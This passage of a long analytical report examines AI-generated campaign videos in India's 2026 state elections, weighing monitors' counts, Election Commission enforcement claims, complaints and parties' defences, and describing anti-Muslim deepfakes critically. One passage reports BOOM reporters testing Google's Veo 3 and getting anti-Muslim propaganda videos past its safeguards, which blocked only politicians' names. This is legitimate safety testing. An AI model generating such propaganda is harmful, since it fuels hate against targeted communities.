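Politooons published polished reels in Assamese and Hindi that warned of "infiltrators" and presented Sarma as a strong leader. According to BOOM (2026), DAHRD considers the account a coordinated operation rather than one person's work, but nobody has publicly established who runs it. If the BJP does, the party had a huge undeclared outlet for unlabelled AI video. If an enthusiastic supporter does, the Commission's advisory does not apply to the account, although Instagram's duties under the IT Rules are the same either way. The 40 million views also do not mean 40 million viewers, let alone voters in Assam, because one person who watches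 ten reels adds at least ten views and people watch Hindi reels all over northern India.

DAHRD's estimate of the network's potential reach is worse. DAHRD adds up the followers of all 273 accounts, 407.4 million in total, and reasons that with 1% engagement a single AI post could reach four million people, or a sixth of Assam's registered voters. This counts a person 20 times if they follow 20 of the accounts and assumes that every account shares the post. It also treats all the followers as if they lived in Assam, although by DAHRD's own figures the combined following is about 17 times the state's electorate. The average AI post outside Politooons got 16,000 views.

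Several other totals in the press coverage do not fit together:

- DAHRD reportedly counted just over 100,000 likes on all 432 posts, but 4.57 million on the Politooons posts alone. One of these must be wrong or must measure something else.
- BOOM reports that 64 AI posts on Facebook and 108 on Instagram remained unlabelled. That makes 172, or 40% of the 432, yet BOOM also writes that most of the posts had no AI disclosure, and Scroll reports that the platforms applied no labels at all.
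- The Federal gives monthly totals of 70 AI posts in January, 58 in February and 18 in March. These add up to 146, which leaves 286 posts for November, December and the first days of April.

The last mismatch may well arise because the monthly totals of 146 come from the data for an earlier DAHRD report on the Assam campaign. According to The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content*, DAHRD examined 8,635 posts for that report and identified 158 as AI-generated, with nearly 1.4 million views in total. The Quint dates those 158 posts to the three months before the election, which is the reason for linking them to the monthly totals. This is a guess, but it fits better than 286 posts appearing outside the three busiest months of the campaign.

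AI posts made up 1.8% of the sample in DAHRD's earlier report and 17.5% in its later one, probably because the group chose different posts to examine. The average AI post in the earlier sample got about 9,000 views, and the total of 1.4 million is too small to include the Politooons reels that later drew 40.2 million. Neither percentage therefore measures the share of AI in Assam's online campaign as a whole. The raw count is more useful, as the group found several hundred posts that look AI-made, many of them without a label.

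DAHRD also describes a "six-tier content factory", in which material passes from pages linked to Sarma and other leaders to party pages, friendly media, local networks and finally WhatsApp groups. High-volume AI accounts supply more of it. Its main evidence for coordination is that the same videos appeared on many accounts within hours, but that could also happen if the accounts simply followed one another and liked the same clips. However, an independent study of paid advertising in Assam (BOOM, 2026) found "shadow" pages that posed as local news outlets and ran one-sided political posts. They did not all favour the BJP. One page, which called itself a polling platform, paid to ask whether the state's BJP government was "one of the most corrupt".

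### What the videos showed

Gogoi was the main target in Assam. DAHRD counted 31 deepfakes of him, some from official party accounts. On 7 January the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI video of him in a lungi (a wrapped garment) and a Muslim prayer cap, meeting Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Around Republic Day, 26 January, it posted another of him reciting Pakistan's national anthem. A state cabinet minister's verified account also carried a video portraying him as a Pakistani agent. Six more AI videos showed his wife, Elizabeth Colburn, who holds no public office, in intimate or religiously charged scenes.

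The two dated deepfakes are about as clear as such cases get, since they show a real candidate doing things he never did. Those two and the shooting video, the three most notorious AI videos from the BJP's Assam account, all went up before the national labelling rules took effect on 20 February. A monitor can fairly object that the platforms left the Gogoi deepfakes online without labels after that date, but that complaint is about old posts rather than new ones.

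Much of the other material was about Muslims of Bengali origin, whom BJP leaders often portray as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, although some of their families have lived in Assam since the 1800s. Some videos showed invented border crossings, and others showed people talking to the camera. An account called Axomiyafiles, for example, used AI-generated young Assamese women who talked about their culture, with political hints mixed in, and drew about 161,000 views.

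Bellingcat's December count is the best evidence on how much hate speech the parties posted themselves. Bellingcat judged 194 of the BJP's 499 posts in the two states to be hate speech under the United Nations' definition, which covers discrimination against people for inherent characteristics such as religion or national origin. The largest group, 66 posts, called Bangladeshi or Bengali-origin Muslims "infiltrators" or "foreigners". None of the 56 AI posts from Congress and the TMC met the definition. But Bellingcat gives no hate-speech figure for those two parties' other posts, so the parties can be compared only on AI material.

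Only 31 of the BJP's 194 hateful posts contained obvious AI, so a perfectly enforced labelling rule would have left at least most of the other 163 unchanged. But based on Bellingcat's figures, the party's AI posts were about twice as likely to be hateful as its other posts, at 74% (31 of 42) compared with 36% (163 of 457). In Assam, 24 of its 28 AI posts were hateful. This doesn't show that AI made the party more hostile, because the party may have turned to AI when it wanted pictures it couldn't film or photograph, such as a city overrun by invaders.

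The West Bengal videos are useful evidence because several were posted after the rules took effect. Alt News describes a clip posted by the BJP's youth wing on 10 March that shows Mamata Banerjee as an "Evil Queen" from Bengali folk tales, erasing Bengali culture with the help of men in lungis. On 2 April the BJP's state account posted AI-generated scenes of Hindu families at prayer, followed by men in skullcaps who storm the neighbourhood at night and set houses on fire. On 10 April it posted a video in which a woman presses the voting button for the TMC and finds that a hijab has replaced her sari.

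A reel from the BJP's state Instagram account comes closest to a conventional deepfake. Alt News gives no date for it. In the reel, an AI version of Firhad Hakim, the mayor of Kolkata, announces "mini Pakistan" clusters across the state, a phrase from a real controversy about him a decade earlier. The reel then shows crowds crossing a barbed-wire border and rioting in Kolkata.

Alt News did not count the videos or record which had labels, and it looked only at the BJP. It writes that AI videos drove the party's social media campaign, but Bellingcat had found obvious AI in fewer than 5% of the same branch's posts in December. The branch may well have used far more AI by April. The Alt News examples show that official accounts were posting hostile AI videos after 20 February and during the campaign, more clearly than any of the counts do.

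Anti-Muslim AI imagery was also well established before campaigning began in these states. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), a US research group, gathered 1,326 AI-generated images and videos targeting Muslims, posted by 297 accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. The number rose sharply after January 2024. The group deliberately chose accounts known for hateful posts, so its total doesn't measure how common the material was. In September 2025 the Assam BJP's X account posted an AI video about a Muslim takeover of the state. Critics accused the party of "open hate-mongering", according to The Independent's *Backlash against ‘hate-mongering’ BJP video targeting Muslims in Assam*. Vocal2Local News' *Scrolling through Assam BJP’s X handle* (2025) reports that the post had nearly five million views before it disappeared in October. That is almost as many views as DAHRD later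 counted for all 330 AI posts outside Politooons.

DAHRD also argues that the videos led to policy. It describes a "propaganda-to-policy pipeline", in which AI content about "land jihad", an alleged Muslim plot to acquire Hindu land, led to a law in February 2026 restricting land sales to Muslims in some areas. The evidence for this is thin. A governing party that wants such a law will both campaign for it and pass it, so the videos could have preceded the law without causing it.

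### Alleged breaches without visible penalties

The monitors' second charge is that the videos went unpunished. DAHRD lists 119 breaches of the Model Code of Conduct and classes 84 of them as high-severity. It traces 15 to Sarma's personal account. According to BOOM, none of the 119 led to a public takedown, warning or penalty, and all the posts were still online weeks later.

The 119 breaches are DAHRD's own findings, not rulings by the Election Commission or a court, and they are not a count of missing labels. The Code took effect only on 15 March, and if The Federal's monthly figures are roughly right, DAHRD found 18 AI posts in the whole of March. In that case, most of the 119 either did not involve AI (hostile speeches and ordinary posts, for example) or dated from before the Code applied. The 119 are probably not a subset of the 432 AI posts.

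Evidence from Congress is consistent with DAHRD's. The party complained to the police in September 2025 about BJP videos that used AI to target Gogoi and Muslims, and again in February about the shooting video. Its Assam spokesman, Aman Wadud, told Bellingcat that as far as he knew, the police had taken no action on either complaint. Wadud speaks for a rival party, but he would probably have known if the governing party's social media team had been prosecuted. The courts were also slow. Rizwan reports that the Supreme Court sent people who petitioned it over the shooting video to the High Court in Guwahati, Assam's largest city. DAHRD notes that a hearing on hate speech was set for 21 April, 12 days after Assam had voted.

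DAHRD found that Meta and X removed none of the posts it documented. The shooting video came down, but probably because the party deleted it. When Bellingcat sent both companies its December findings, Meta replied that it was reviewing the posts and would act on any violations. X had not replied by publication.

These are reasonable grounds for saying that particular posts went unpunished, but not that nobody enforced the rules. Outsiders can see public penalties and notice when posts disappear, but they can't see private warnings to parties. DAHRD also finished its work before Assam voted, when Tamil Nadu and West Bengal still had weeks of campaigning left. The Election Commission's total of some 11,000 actions against online content could be accurate even if none of them involved DAHRD's 119 cases.

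The monitors' established findings are narrower but still awkward for the authorities. Official accounts of major parties posted AI material without the labels the Commission required, and neither The Quint nor DAHRD found a public penalty for any of it. The Commission could identify the parties responsible and already had their addresses.

### Whether there was a surge

Nobody has shown that AI content surged in the 2026 state elections, because nobody has counted the same kind of content in the same way at these elections and an earlier one. Many accounts of the campaign still describe a surge, and DAHRD implies one by using the word "first".

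The Quint's totals for the 2024 general election and the 2026 state elections cover different things, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other. For 2024, its WebQoof team's *Election Fact-Check Analysis* is based on 110 fact-checks of false claims on every topic, from old footage to invented quotations. The 19 items from 2026 are unlabelled AI visuals, many of which made no false claim.

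BOOM's fact-check counts come closest to a consistent series. Its fact-checks involving AI rose only from 97 in 2023 to 108 in 2024, then doubled in 2025, according to Chowdhury (2026) in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, found 12 AI fabrications among BOOM's 258 fact-checks on the general election, or just under 5%. For the Bihar election of late 2025, Chowdhury lists nine deepfakes of political leaders among 77 fact-checks, or about 12%. These election figures are rougher because the categories differ and the numbers are small, but they fit a real increase in the AI fakes that reach fact-checkers. BOOM has not released a comparable figure for April 2026. Rizwan writes that AI content circulated "at scale" in those elections but gives no total for all five places.

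Fact-checkers' totals also leave out most of what parties do with AI, because fact-checkers have no reason to debunk a reel promoting a welfare scheme. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, found a wider range of political uses of AI than journalists and fact-checkers had expected. The number of debunked deepfakes could therefore stay flat even if AI campaigning grew several times over.

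Older kinds of fakery also persisted. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 pieces of election misinformation that year and found that simple edits and old footage were still more common than AI. *Digital Faultlines* (2026), by the Indian fact-checking group DFRAC, named recycled old videos as one of the most pervasive tactics in West Bengal but did not count them.

The only earlier Indian measurement based on a proper sample is from WhatsApp. For *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) collected group data donated by 3,547 people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, between March and July 2024. The researchers drew a random tenth of about 2.1 million images. One AI model picked out likely AI images, a second checked them, and people reviewed the 3,158 that remained. After correcting for AI images that the first filter missed, Chauchard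 and Garimella estimated that about 1.1% of all the images were AI-generated, with a plausible range of 0.9% to 1.8%. Most were greetings and devotional pictures. Only 3.7% of the AI images were explicitly political, or about four in every 10,000 images overall.

The gap between that 1.1% and Bellingcat's 9.3% or DAHRD's 17.5% doesn't show that AI use rose sharply, because the three studies sampled different things. Chauchard and Garimella measured still images in ordinary people's private groups in another state, while Bellingcat looked at photos and videos from political professionals and DAHRD at posts from accounts it had chosen to watch. Party accounts may already have been using far more AI than family groups in 2024. To find out, someone would have to apply Bellingcat's method to the party accounts' posts from that year, which would take fairly little work for posts that are still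 online.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) made such a comparison for the United States, using automated detection on candidates' websites, posts on X and emails from several election years. It found that AI content had increased significantly since 2024, though not in every type of race, and found only one disclosure of AI use in the dataset. AI still accounted for less than 10% of every type of content it examined. AI content could likewise have surged in India and still been a small part of what the parties posted.

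## The government's and Election Commission's case that the rules were enforced

The authorities say officials prepared for AI content before the campaign and acted on it throughout. On 11 March, four days before it announced the elections, the Election Commission called senior staff of the large social media companies to its Delhi headquarters to discuss deepfakes and quicker responses to complaints. It met the companies again on 19 March, this time with the states' chief electoral officers and the police, according to India Today NE's *EC cracks down on digital poll campaigns* (2026). State IT officers monitored posts during the campaign. Archana Patnaik, Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer, warned that misleading or unlawful AI content would be removed from party accounts within three hours of being detected or reported, according to ThePrint's *Misleading, unlawful AI-generated political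 ads will be taken down* (2026). The Election Commission announced that by 19 April officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 posts and links, or about 300 a day.

This case has considerable merit. A false message that the polling date has moved does the same damage whether AI produced it or someone typed it, so officers with limited time have reason to sort posts by harm rather than by the tool used. Monitors' methods also tend to miss successful enforcement. If a platform removes a video within an hour, a fact-checker who searches for unlabelled videos a week later won't find it, and the sample will include only videos that stayed up.

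But the Commission has not published how many of the 11,000 actions concerned AI, let alone missing labels.

### What the Commission counted

The Commission's figure of 11,000 refers to "such" posts, meaning the Model Code violations, threats to law and order and false narratives that state officers were watching for. The labelling requirement is in a separate paragraph of the same press note, which gives no number. The 11,000 could include unlabelled AI videos that also broke the Code, but they could also include text posts that had nothing to do with AI.

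"Action" is just as broad. The Commission uses it to cover removal of content, first information reports (FIRs, which Indian police file to open a criminal case), clarifications and rebuttals. A clarification or rebuttal leaves the original post online. The Commission gave no figure for any of the four, so its statement doesn't show how many posts were removed.

Several accounts of the figure claim more than the Commission's note supports. The news agency IANS reported that 11,000 illegal posts "have been removed", under the headline *ECI Cracks Down on AI Election Content, Removes 11,000 Posts* (2026). Sarkar and Mittal, in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, present it as a figure for the West Bengal election, although it covers all five places. Tushar Panchal, a campaign consultant who has written the most detailed assessment of the Commission's record, writes that a substantial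 proportion of the posts involved misleading or AI-generated content, but the note doesn't support that either.

The count also stopped on 19 April, before Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, which have 528 of the 824 seats, had voted. The Commission does not seem to have published a final total, although it published many other totals. In a press note of 7 May, the Election Commission of India's *General Elections to Legislative Assemblies and bye-elections 2026* (2026), officials valued the cash, liquor, drugs and other inducements they had seized at about 14.4 billion rupees, some 40% more than in 2021. They broke this down by state and type, and reported the volume of liquor to the hundredth of a litre. The next day, in a note with the same heading, *General Elections to Legislative Assemblies and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Commission announced 14 statistical reports on electors, turnout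 and results, all published within 72 hours of the vote count. Its list of their contents includes nothing on social media posts.

State officials were no more precise. Kerala's police defended their removals by saying only that they had dealt with "a significant number of URLs", according to Rediff's *'BJP seal' on affidavit* (2026).

### Why C-Vigil does not measure labelling

According to the 19 April press note, people lodged 323,099 complaints between 15 March and 19 April through C-Vigil, the Commission's app for reporting breaches of the Model Code. Officials resolved 310,393 of them, about 96%, within a target of 100 minutes. These figures cover Model Code complaints in general, so they are not evidence about AI.

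The Commission designed C-Vigil for offences on the ground. Someone who sees a party worker handing out cash, or a poster where posters aren't allowed, films it and sends the location, and a field team goes to look. An Instagram reel has no physical location for a team to inspect. People may have used the app to report AI videos anyway, but the Commission doesn't break down the complaints by subject, and it reports them separately from the 11,000 posts. Even if all of those posts had started as C-Vigil complaints, they would make up only 3.4% of the total. The complaints counted as "resolved" may also include some that a team looked into and dismissed.

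The Commission publishes how often its staff meet the app's 100-minute target. But it has published no such rate for the three-hour limit on misleading AI content, so outsiders cannot tell whether platforms or parties usually met it.

Meeting the three-hour deadline would not always have been enough. Sarkar and Mittal point to a purported sting video that showed a West Bengal minister, Bratya Basu, taking bribes. It appeared hours before the second phase of voting, and BJP leaders shared it. They don't establish that AI produced the video, but the timing problem is the same for a deepfake. A platform could remove a deepfake within three hours of a notice and still be too late for people who had seen it on their way to vote.

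### What happened to individual complaints

Since the totals don't separate out AI, the next best evidence is what happened to the people who complained about particular videos. The best-documented cases, including one that the police opened at the Commission's request, are these:

| Complaint or case | Where | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Congress on the BJP's "Assam without BJP" video, September 2025 | Guwahati police | Inquiry, with no criminal case at that point |
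| Congress on the video of Himanta Biswa Sarma shooting at Muslims, 10 February | Guwahati police | Criminal case registered, according to Sarma |
| AI video featuring Narendra Modi, 26 March | Kerala police | Criminal case against X and the user |
| Kunki Chowdhury on fabricated videos of her, 4 April | Guwahati police | Investigation begun |
| Trinamool on a video of Mamata Banerjee, during the campaign | West Bengal's chief electoral officer | None reported |
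| BJP on Trinamool's videos of Modi and Amit Shah, 16 April | Election Commission | None reported |

Trinamool's complaint was the most direct test of the labelling rules, because it cited the Commission's October 2025 advisory. According to Millennium Post's *TMC accuses BJP of circulating ‘deepfake’ video targeting Mamata*, the video showed Banerjee helping Muslim families to enter the state illegally while Hindu families lost their homes. It ended with a voice warning viewers to "mend their ways". Trinamool said the BJP had failed to take the video down after someone flagged it. The party asked for its removal, criminal cases against BJP leaders, and formal notices requiring them to explain themselves. It also wanted the Commission to add the cost of the video to the BJP's declared election spending, which the Commission already audits.

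Trinamool also alleged "corrupt practices" under the Representation of the People Act, which include false statements about a candidate's character. The Commission could not have ruled on those during the campaign, because only a High Court can do so, after a losing candidate or a voter challenges the result. If the charge succeeds, the court can void the winner's election. This severe penalty could apply to some deepfakes, but only long after voters have seen the video. It also depends on whether the statement was false, not on whether the video was labelled.

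On 16 April the BJP made a similar complaint against Trinamool, asking the Commission to make the party take down AI videos of Modi and home minister Shah, Udaya News reported. Neither party seems to have got a public ruling.

Kunki Chowdhury, a 27-year-old first-time candidate in Guwahati, went to the police five days before Assam voted. Sarma had claimed that her mother posted about eating beef and supported Pakistan, and fake videos of both women followed. Chowdhury alleged that some of the uploaders had links to the BJP. ThePrint's *Assam polls* (2026) reports that a police officer said an investigation had begun. The Assam Tribune's *AJP’s Kunki files deepfake complaint; gets backing from FM Sitharaman’s spouse* reports that her complaint identified a video she had posted on Instagram on 2 April as the source of the forgery. Investigators could compare the original with the altered version,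 which should have made the forgery easy to prove. She asked the police to get the videos removed or blocked, but the reports don't record whether they did. The IT Rules would have given the platform two hours to act on an impersonation complaint sent to it directly.

The two Congress complaints in Assam went differently. A senior officer confirmed that the police had received the first but had not registered an FIR, according to Madhyamam's *Cong files complaint against Assam BJP's AI video*. The Supreme Court then took up a separate request to remove the same video and asked X and the two governments concerned to respond, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues notice on plea seeking removal of BJP Assam video*. The post disappeared in October, but it is unclear whether the court's notice was the reason.

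The second complaint got further. Congress legislators filed it with the police on 10 February, three days after the shooting video appeared (ThePrint, *Assam Cong files police complaint against BJP over controversial video of CM*). Sarma said the next day that the police had registered a case and that a BJP worker had also complained (The Assam Tribune, *Guwahati police register case over deleted BJP ‘point-blank shot’ video*). If so, the Congress spokesman who told Bellingcat he knew of no police action on either complaint was slightly wrong. Registering a case is only the first step, though, and no prosecution seems to have followed. News Arena India reported that the Assam BJP removed its social media co-convenor, Ron Vikash Gaurav, on 12 February. This is the only known penalty for anyone at a party in any of these cases, and the party imposed it itself, before either the amended IT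 Rules or the Model Code took effect.

### Where officials did move quickly

The Kerala case shows that the authorities could act fast. In the same week, election officials mistakenly sent out a copy of a 2019 Commission letter bearing the seal of the BJP's Kerala unit. The chief electoral officer's office called this a clerical error. South First's *Shooting the messenger* (2026) reports that the Kerala police told platforms to take down posts about it by news outlets and public figures, on the grounds that the posts insulted the Commission and could harm the election. The document was real, so a rule about synthetic content was not relevant.

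On 26 March the police opened the case over an AI video featuring Modi, reportedly at the Commission's request. They named both X and the user who posted the video, and the alleged offences included intentional insult, according to The Wire's *Kerala Police File FIR Against X User Over AI Video Featuring PM*. Pinarayi Vijayan, then the chief minister, objected that the Commission was blocking criticism and said the police were no longer under his control. A day later, Kerala's chief electoral officer had to explain why Meta had taken down part of an interview with the leader of the opposition, V. D. Satheesan. He called the removal accidental and said officials had asked Meta to block only the comments, according to South First's *‘Accidental’ takedown, lingering questions* (2026).

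Police in West Bengal arrested Garga Chatterjee, the founder of the Bengali nationalist group Bangla Pokkho, in May after election officials complained about his posts on voting machines. He had allegedly ignored two summonses, according to Metro Vaartha's *Bangla Pokko leader Garga Chatterjee arrested for spreading misinformation on EVMs*.

The authorities did enforce rules about online posts, sometimes within days and with criminal charges. But the posts in these three episodes mostly concerned the Commission, the voting process or the prime minister, and there is no record of comparable results from the opposition's complaints about AI videos of its own leaders. This suggests that enforcement was uneven but doesn't prove it, because the few cases that newspapers reported are a poor sample of 11,000 actions. Reporters write about arrests and mistaken takedowns, but rarely about a deepfake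 that a platform removed at an officer's request. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the list of actions.

### What an audit would need

Panchal argues that nobody can reconcile the Commission's figure with the monitors' findings, because the Commission has published no method, no baseline and no record of what happened to each post. His firm, WarRoom Strategies, advises political parties and has produced AI-assisted campaign material, and some of the rules he proposes would govern his own industry. He says that none of the clients concerned appears in the incidents he discusses. His interest matters for judging his proposals, but the measurement argument does not depend on his word, since anyone can read the Commission's press note and see that it omits this information.

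He is a little generous to the other side. He calls the monitors' work "audits", although neither The Quint nor DAHRD drew a proper sample. A real audit, on his specification, would need:

- a definition of an incident, with a stated reason for believing that AI produced the item
- a denominator, meaning the whole set of campaign posts from which the auditors drew their sample
- a published method for detecting and classifying AI content, with a check on how often two reviewers agree
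- a sample of posts from official party and candidate accounts, which reviewers compare with the labelling standard
- a record of each enforcement action, including what officials did, how quickly, and with what result

The most important of these is the denominator, the number of videos parties posted. Suppose 2,000 of the Commission's 11,000 actions concerned unlabelled AI videos. That would be strong enforcement if parties had posted 2,500 such videos, but weak if they had posted 200,000. Even a detailed count of actions can't show what share of AI videos carried labels, because it leaves out the videos that complied and the ones officials never noticed.

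Measuring compliance would not be especially difficult. A random sample of 400 AI posts from official accounts would be enough to estimate the share with labels to within about five percentage points, provided the reviewers could recognise AI reliably. They would have to save each post soon after it appeared, before anyone could delete it or add a label. The Commission has an advantage over outside monitors because its October 2025 advisory requires parties to keep records of all their AI-generated campaign material. It could ask for those records and check them against the published posts. Parties might leave out their worst videos, so the Commission would also need its own sample. Panchal describes the lack of measurement as "a choice, not a constraint", which seems fair given that the Commission counts liquor to the hundredth of a litre.

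### Brazil's penalties

An audit would show how often parties broke the labelling rule, but the Commission would still have no set penalty to impose. Brazil's rules go beyond labelling. Its Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes, approved a resolution on AI in February 2024, in time for that year's municipal elections. The resolution requires labels on AI-assisted campaign material. It also bans synthetic audio or video that alters or recreates a person's face or voice to help or harm a candidate, even if the person consents or is dead. Under that rule, the video of Tamil Nadu's C. N. Annadurai asking for votes would have been illegal even with a label.

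Brazil's penalties are graduated, and in the 2026 general election a candidate who used deepfakes could lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat. Brazil also barred anyone from publishing or promoting new AI-altered campaign content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, which at least addresses last-minute fakes. India's silence period is shorter and has no special rule for AI.

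Violations must still be detected before they can be penalised. Researchers who followed Brazil's 2024 campaign had persistent trouble detecting undeclared AI content at scale, and parties' own declarations proved unreliable. India would have the same difficulty with anonymous pages, but less with unlabelled reels on official party accounts, where it is clear who is responsible and a modest fine might be enough. Losing a seat over a missing label on a video about a welfare scheme would be absurd, and a penalty that harsh would probably go unused.

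India's Election Commission is not a court, and Parliament has given it no power to fine parties, so it cannot simply copy the Brazilian model. Panchal suggests that it could still use its existing powers to turn its advisories into a standing order with fixed consequences, from censure to referral for corrupt practices.

### Official steps since the elections

The Commission has not announced any such order. Its main public response has been to train media officers. It trained more than 350, from all the states and union territories, in June (*ECI holds One-day conference for Media and Communication Officers*, 2026) and about 200 more in July. At the July event, Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned that "motivated actors" were spreading deepfakes and other synthetic content to erode trust in institutions (*ECI holds Third One-Day Conference for Media and Communication Officers*, 2026).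 The sessions covered press notes, misinformation and how to reach young voters, but the published programme doesn't mention checking whether parties label their videos.

The government's 6 August statement about deepfakes almost certainly described rules already in force, though some newspapers took it for a new policy. ThePrint's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026) quotes the statement as describing amendments "made on February 10, 2026", and every deadline in the statement matches the existing rules. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) reported them as draft rules that MeitY had released for consultation. Juris Hour reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, had outlined the same rules to the lower house of Parliament on 25 March. The government repeated in the statement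 that companies which neglect their duties lose safe harbour, but press reports of the statement don't name any company that has.

Prasada did mention three research projects at the Indian Institutes of Technology and elsewhere: Saakshya, which uses several AI agents to detect deepfakes; AI Vishleshak, which looks for forged audio and video; and a system for spotting cloned voices in real time. He also cited SAHYOG, a government portal that automatically sends removal notices to platforms, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The detection tools might eventually help with the problem that Brazil ran into, though Prasada is not reported to have said that election officials used any of them in April. SAHYOG could be useful sooner, because a central portal for removal notices presumably logs who asked for what and when, which is a good part of the enforcement record that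 Panchal wants.

Seven more states, including Uttar Pradesh and Gujarat, are due to vote in 2027. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that intelligence officials expect hostile groups to release 100 to 150 deepfakes of politicians a day as those elections approach, up from five to ten normally. The officials are anonymous and don't explain how they got these numbers. They blame "anti-national elements" at home and across the border, and worry most about Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur. The threat may be real, but their warning leaves out the parties' own accounts.

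## The parties' case that AI video is ordinary campaigning

Politicians who use AI video see it as a new tool for an old kind of campaigning. Indian parties have long mocked each other in cartoons, songs and street plays. Party workers in West Bengal paint caricatures of their opponents on walls, and the DMK leaders Annadurai and Karunanidhi both wrote for the stage and the cinema. Nobody expected an actor playing a corrupt minister to tell the audience he was acting. If voters can see just as easily that an AI reel is made up, a labelling rule penalises parties for their choice of tool even though they have deceived nobody.

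This argument applies well to Pandabeshwar, a constituency near the industrial city of Durgapur in West Bengal. Local Trinamool workers started campaigning there in February, before anyone had named a candidate. They posted AI videos showing Jitendra Tewari, the BJP politician they expected to face, as Gabbar Singh, the bandit in the film *Sholay*. *Gabbar Vs Gabbar On Phone Screens* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes other clips in which Tewari runs from a pack of dogs or grovels to party leaders for the nomination. BJP supporters replied by portraying the sitting Trinamool legislator, Narendranath Chakraborty, as Gabbar, threatening to stop payments under a state welfare scheme. Residents compared the videos to old comics and enjoyed sharing them.

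Chakraborty's defence was that "this is the era of AI" and that his party's workers had learnt to use it. Tewari said that he had not asked anyone to make such videos and could not fully control his supporters. He added that he would never post a picture of a "sand and coal thief" like Chakraborty on his own accounts.

Neither side needed a film crew, which supports the claim that AI helps poorer campaigns compete. *Cheap, Fast, Cinematic* (Chowdhury, 2025) describes how BOOM's reporters tested the safeguards of Veo 3, Google's video generator, by using it to make three photorealistic anti-Muslim propaganda videos in minutes. One showed men in skullcaps and women in burqas breaching a border fence. The generator blocked the names of politicians such as Mamata Banerjee and Himanta Biswa Sarma but accepted the prompts about Muslims. But low prices help those who attack a small campaign, as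 happened to Kunki Chowdhury, the first-time candidate in Guwahati, as much as they help the campaign itself. A large party also keeps its advantage in followers and advertising money, however little the video costs.

Congress has given the fullest defence. Its Assam spokesman, Aman Wadud, told Bellingcat that some of the party's videos were obviously AI and that it did not intend to mislead anyone. He also said Congress used AI "in a creative manner", without violating people's dignity or making false accusations. Wadud was claiming both that viewers could recognise the AI and that the content was decent, but a video can easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

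The DMK, the TVK and the Left seem to have said little in public to justify their own AI material. Some of it needs little justification. The DMK's films about welfare schemes were ordinary self-promotion, and the TVK's hologram showed its own leader at its own rallies. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), could make a similar case for its 2024 video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a party member who was still alive. The video recreating the late Annadurai is harder to justify because he could not consent to it.

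### The "point blank" video

The hardest video to defend as ordinary campaigning is one that the BJP's Assam unit posted on X on 7 February, with the caption "Point blank shot". It lasted 18 seconds according to Alt News, or 17 according to Al Jazeera's *AI video of Assam CM Sarma shooting Muslims causes outrage in India*. What looked like real footage of Sarma with an air rifle alternated with AI images of two men in skullcaps and beards, apparently under fire. One was the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi. Another AI image showed Sarma as the hero of a Western. The slogans on screen included "No mercy", "Foreigner-free Assam" and "Why did you not go to Pakistan?" The post had more than a million views before it disappeared.

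At first it was unclear whether the party or X had removed the video. BJP sources then said that the party's national leadership had ordered the Assam unit to delete it and punish those responsible, according to ThePrint's *BJP leadership told Assam unit to kill Himanta shooting video* (2026). Prime Minister Modi was visiting Malaysia, a Muslim-majority country, when the video went up, and Mahua Moitra, a Trinamool member of parliament, had publicly urged Malaysia's prime minister to ask him about it. The embarrassment may have hastened the order, although a senior BJP official cited only "decorum" and guidelines for official accounts.

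The Assam unit's chief spokesperson said that Gaurav, the co-convenor of its social media team, had made and posted the video without permission. The party suspended him and asked for an explanation. Within hours, he thanked "the Right Wing community" for its support. Another spokesman, Rupam Goswami, later told Bellingcat that the party had expelled the person responsible, whereas ThePrint reported only a suspension.

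Gaurav may well have acted alone on one video, but the same unit had posted the film about a Muslim takeover of Assam in September and the deepfakes of Gogoi in January, and the party is not known to have punished anyone for those. The senior official told ThePrint that Gaurav seemed to have been "carried away by the narrative" building up in the state. Sarma had done much to build that narrative. On 27 January he said that he and the BJP were "directly against the Miya", an often derogatory term for Muslims of Bengali origin. He suggested that people push them to leave Assam by giving them trouble, such as paying a Miya rickshaw driver four rupees for a five-rupee ride.

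Sarma gave inconsistent accounts of the video. On 9 February he told reporters that he knew nothing about any video but was ready to go to jail. He told the television channel Times Now that he had not seen it or deleted it. Yet Bellingcat reports that he also said he would post it again, with the men labelled as "Bangladeshis". When asked about this, Goswami said that Bangladeshis "need to be completely suppressed".

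Neither Sarma nor the party's spokesmen seem to have made the bolder defence that the shooting was a metaphor for a tough policy on immigration, as a cartoonist might draw a minister with an axe to represent spending cuts. The people who called the shooting symbolic were critics. Alt News wrote that the video showed Sarma "symbolically shooting Muslims", and the CPI(M) politician Subhashini Ali accused him of symbolically endorsing violence, as The Mooknayak (2026) reports.

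### From police complaints to the High Court

Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads the AIMIM, a party with a mainly Muslim base, complained to the police on 9 February, accusing Sarma of outraging Muslims' religious feelings and promoting enmity between communities. Congress legislators filed their own complaint the next day. The CPI(M), Annie Raja of the Communist Party of India and four Assamese citizens filed three petitions in the Supreme Court, according to The Wire. Chief Justice Surya Kant remarked that political battles tend to reach the court as elections approach, NDTV reported. On 16 February the court told the petitioners to go to the Gauhati High Court, which covers Assam, and asked that court to hear them quickly.

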